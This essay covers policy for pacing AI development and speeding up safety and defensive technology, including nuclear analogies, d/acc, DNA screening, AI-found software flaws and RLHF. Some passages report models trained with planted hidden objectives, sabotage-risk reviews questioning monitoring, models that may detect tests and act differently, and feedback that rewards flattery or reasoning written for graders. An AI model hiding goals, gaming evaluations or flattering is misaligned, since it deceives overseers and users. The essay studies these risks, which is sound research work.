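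AI chips differ from enriched uranium in ways that weaken the comparison. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so finding an undeclared stock is enough to alert an inspector. Most AI chips do harmless work, so an inspector has to find out what they are computing. A thief can also copy a model's weights and run the model on any suitable chips, whereas stolen uranium can't be copied. Finally, governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, while private companies with shareholders develop most advanced AI.

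Nuclear deterrence is an even worse model for slowing AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from a reckless bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. But a government would have to guess when a rival's research had become dangerous enough to sabotage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A country that builds a bomb also normally keeps control of it, while the main fear about superintelligence is that its developers would lose control. A government that understood this would have a reason for restraint even without rivals.

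### When waiting is worth the cost

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of technology speed limits, a regulator caps the pace of a technology and adjusts the cap as it learns about the dangers, either by waiting or from the technology's use.

An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the trade-off. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause irreversible harm of 500 once people use it widely. Releasing it now means an expected harm of 50. Each year of waiting gives researchers a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The first year cuts the expected harm from 50 to 20, which far outweighs the 10 in lost benefits. The second cuts it to 8, which just outweighs them. A third would cut it by less than 5, so the regulator should allow release after two years. If researchers could find the flaw only through use, waiting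 would achieve nothing, and a small trial would be better.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume a single regulator, but AI has many. In the example, suppose a rival country has a 50% chance each year of releasing the same technology unchecked, and the resulting harm would reach everyone. Waiting then prevents only half as much harm, 15 in the first year and 6 in the second, so the regulator should still wait, but for one year instead of two.

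The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, makes a broader case for restraint. He distinguishes between making AI safer, evaluating its risks, and holding back when the risks are too high. Safety research may not keep up with capabilities, and discovering a danger does little good if competition makes it impossible for the developer to stop. Developers could use the time gained by holding back for safety research, including research done by AI systems that are capable enough to help but not yet dangerous.

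The usual objection to slowing AI, made by Bessent, is that restraint hands the lead to China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind and learns from American work, but less so as the gap closes. A slowdown longer than the present gap of 6 to 12 months would need China's agreement or much tighter limits on its chips.

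Another reply is that AI may be the best defence against AI. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, because defenders will need them to secure computer systems and stop hostile agents. This argument supports giving defenders early access to new models, but it does not show that every lab should train as fast as it can.

Delay also means more deaths if AI would have cured diseases. Nick Bostrom has argued that this is a strong reason, for people alive today, not to wait too long. About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion. Even if superintelligence would end all of those deaths at once, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within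 a decade above 10%. If he is right, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it removed a tenth of that risk. Supporters of a slowdown therefore have to show that labs and governments would use the time well enough to reduce the risk by that much.

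## Attempts to speed up AI safety and defensive technology

Governments, labs and donors can also try to speed up safety work, with or without a slowdown in AI development. It is usually easier to win support for this than for a slowdown, because researchers welcome new grants but resist limits on their work.

### Bostrom's proposal and its revisions

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought governments probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. But he thought they could influence how quickly different technologies arrived, and perhaps in what order. For example, he wanted them to delay biological weapons and speed up vaccines, sensors and protective gear.

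A common objection to cutting research is that somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom, quoted in *Differential technological development*, observed that scientists almost never make this argument when a government offers them more money, although it would apply equally well.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues refined the proposal in 2022 by describing three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a dangerous one. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

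| Type | How it reduces the risk | Example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the dangerous technology | Carbon capture at a coal plant | Training a model to be honest |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing it | Vaccines | Fixing software that an AI could hack |
| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Solar power | A narrow tool in place of a general agent |

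The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), concludes that governments can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and sometimes change its timing. The policy needs both.

Safety features also work better when engineers include them from the start. Sandberg's example is the coded locks that the United States began adding to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The armed forces resented them, took years to install them properly and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

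### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has popularised a version of the idea called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin (2025) adds in *d/acc* that protective technology should not concentrate power, because the authority in charge may be the danger. Mass surveillance does not meet this condition, although Bostrom had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Buterin prefers clean indoor air, cheap tests and secure software, which protect people whoever is in power.

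Defences of this kind can work in combination even if each is weak. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. Air filters halve that to 1.5, and enough people stay home after a positive home test to cut it by another 40%, to 0.9. The outbreak then shrinks, though neither measure would have stopped it alone.

One objection Buterin found especially compelling was that these defences could take decades to build, while AI that surpasses people might be only a few years away. He responded with two policies that go beyond acceleration. The first would make people and companies liable for the harm their AI does. Liability might also extend to the owners of any equipment the AI hacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop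 working unless several international bodies all signed a new authorisation each week. Buterin calls both policies stopgaps because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

### Who pays, and what counts as defence

Companies invest in safety when their own customers are in obvious danger. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never recovered from its early crashes, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, calls this a safety loop. It works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. An AI company would gain most of the profit from a more capable model but suffer only a small part of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe. Governments can change these incentives with taxes, liability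 or regulation, as they did when they made CFC substitutes worth developing.

It is also hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A shield against nuclear missiles protects the country that owns it, but might also make that country more willing to strike first. An army that has vaccinated its own side against a disease can use that disease as a weapon. Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could speed up defences against self-replicating nanomachines. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Experts can also misjudge a technology's military uses. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design stealth bombers.

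Sandberg replies that foresight is often unreliable but not useless. It is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, as with a virus altered to spread faster, or when the technology improves gradually. He also thinks people disagree less about what would make a technology safer than about whether it is good. Foresight is least reliable for general-purpose technologies, including AI. Nielsen advises having several independent groups judge each project and repeating the exercise as circumstances change. He also thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, because a ban, like a door lock, can be worth having even if someone determined can get past it.

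### What the money has bought

The leading AI labs do not publish what they spend on safety research, so nobody knows the total. The known grants are small. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million programme that July. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025.

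Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta put about $410 billion into capital projects that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Even $1 billion of worldwide spending on AI safety research would be about 0.25% of that total. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because much of the $410 billion paid for ordinary computing services, and because safety research needs fewer data centres. But safety researchers still need computing power, and labs have not always supplied it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team doing this work less than a year later, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

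Private investors have shown some interest in defensive technology. After Buterin's first essay on the subject, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies building such technology, according to 80,000 Hours.

One biodefence project has produced a large, measurable improvement in the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that they had used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, only on a computer, so that their genes would look unfamiliar. The software missed many of the new versions. After its developers updated it, the software caught about 97% of those most likely to still function. However, a customer can still look for a seller that does no screening.

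AI can do some safety research. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find the problem. Three succeeded. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many attempts. Today's models would probably do better. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. An agent that investigates a new model may report a problem that does not exist or miss a real one, so people still have to check its work.

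### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software security shows more clearly what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. In 2026 Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had fixed 97 that it knew of, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026). In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers.

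The number of fixes had more than doubled, but the share of reported flaws that were fixed had fallen from about 6% to 4%. Maintainers had fixed roughly 22 flaws a month, and at that rate the remaining 4,866 would take about 18 years. The real figures are probably better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and VulnCheck found that Anthropic was at first slow to update the ledger. Some reports were also duplicates, which Anthropic later stopped counting, according to its *About this dashboard*.

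Each step of the process needs people. Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws on its dashboard. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and warned that these might include false alarms. VulnCheck doubts the high success rate, partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five reports, and only one was a real security flaw. A maintainer has to investigate all five, fix the real flaw and check that the fix breaks nothing else.

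Large companies have coped better than volunteer projects because they can assign paid staff. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Money for maintainers might now improve the security of volunteer projects more than a better flaw-finding model would. Delays in fixing flaws are dangerous because attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws.

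Buterin has experimented with ways to fund such work. Under quadratic funding, a sponsor tops up small donations so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred $1 donations receives $10,000, while one with a single $100 donation receives only $100. This rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can turn into a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. In his alternative, deep funding, jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the sponsor relies most on the models that best match the jurors' answers.

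### What METR could not rule out

Labs also need to know whether their safety methods work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

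Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. Evidence left out of the public version also suggested to METR that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

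A lab cannot tell how much a passed safety test lowers the risk unless it knows what share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models. If the test catches 60% of dangerous models, a model that passes still has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous. If it catches 95%, the chance falls to 0.6%.

Some of the lab's practices can weaken the evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the lab exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write what graders like, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone checking for bad intentions. Reassurance based on weak capabilities will also stop being valid as models improve, and better safety methods will have to replace it.

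Outside review can at least improve what companies publish. In May, METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research to reflect changes it expected the company to make.

### Prizes without an agreed test

Sandberg draws on earlier work about when technology can solve a social problem. The solution should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it has worked, and researchers should be improving an existing method. Vaccines and encryption largely met these conditions. Researchers could count infections in a vaccine trial, and codebreakers could show that a cipher was weak by breaking it. Most users also wanted the protection or at least accepted it.

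Alignment mostly fails the second condition. Researchers disagree about what behaviour would prove that a model is aligned. Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous because a model, unlike a cipher, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers also want methods that will work on models more capable than any they can test today.

The Pentagon's DARPA avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting flaws in real software. In the 2025 final, the competing AI systems found 86% of the planted flaws and fixed 68%, up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. The winning team received $4 million. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had no such measure when it offered prizes in 2022 for ways to make a model report what it knows. Its researchers had to judge the arguments in the 197 proposals themselves. The center paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions,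 but none of the proposals solved the problem.

An advance purchase commitment, like the one donors used for pneumococcal vaccine, needs an even clearer test because the buyer has to describe the product before it exists. Suppose a government promises $60 million for a tool that detects deceptive models. A real solution costs $50 million to develop, and a fake that only passes the test costs $5 million. A company interested only in profit will build the fake unless the government has more than a 75% chance of catching it. Nobody can promise those odds for alignment as a whole, so grants are a better choice for research on alignment itself and on how to test it.

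Prizes and purchase commitments are more promising for narrower goals. A government could pay for verified software repairs, DNA screening that catches disguised toxins, or tools that find flaws researchers have secretly planted in a model. It could change the planted flaws each year so that companies could not design tools for one fixed test. Labs may not want to buy tools that delay their own products, so the government would also need to create demand by requiring labs to use the tools or making labs liable for harm.

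### Training from human feedback

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to control. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to give each clip a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B was:

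P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scored one point more than B, for example, the model predicted that people would choose A 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the robot to earn high scores, and it used about 900 comparisons to learn a backflip.

The same method works on written answers. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a small model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT that November, and the product's success led to a rush of investment in AI. Nielsen and others think some safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. The method is also flawed as a safety measure because it rewards a model for answers that people like, including flattering or convincing ones that are wrong.

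Christiano defended the research in 2023, arguing that labs would have found other ways to make their models useful, such as training them on examples of good answers, and would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. He also said safety researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could study where it fails and develop better ones. In his view, these researchers were too few, and too little focused on capability, to account for much of the field's overall progress.

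Such work helps if it brings safeguards forward by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose dangerous AI is eight years away and adequate safeguards are ten years away. A method that brings safeguards two years closer and dangerous AI one year closer shrinks the gap from two years to one. If it brings dangerous AI three years closer, the gap grows to three. Nobody has measured either effect for human feedback. Christiano's argument gives a reason to doubt that the technique itself caused a large acceleration, but it is less convincing about the investment that followed ChatGPT, since a less polished product might have attracted much less money.

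Funders can reduce this risk by choosing work that does little to improve a product, such as audits or protection against model theft. But labs adopted human feedback quickly because it made their models easier to sell, and they have less reason to adopt safety methods without that benefit.
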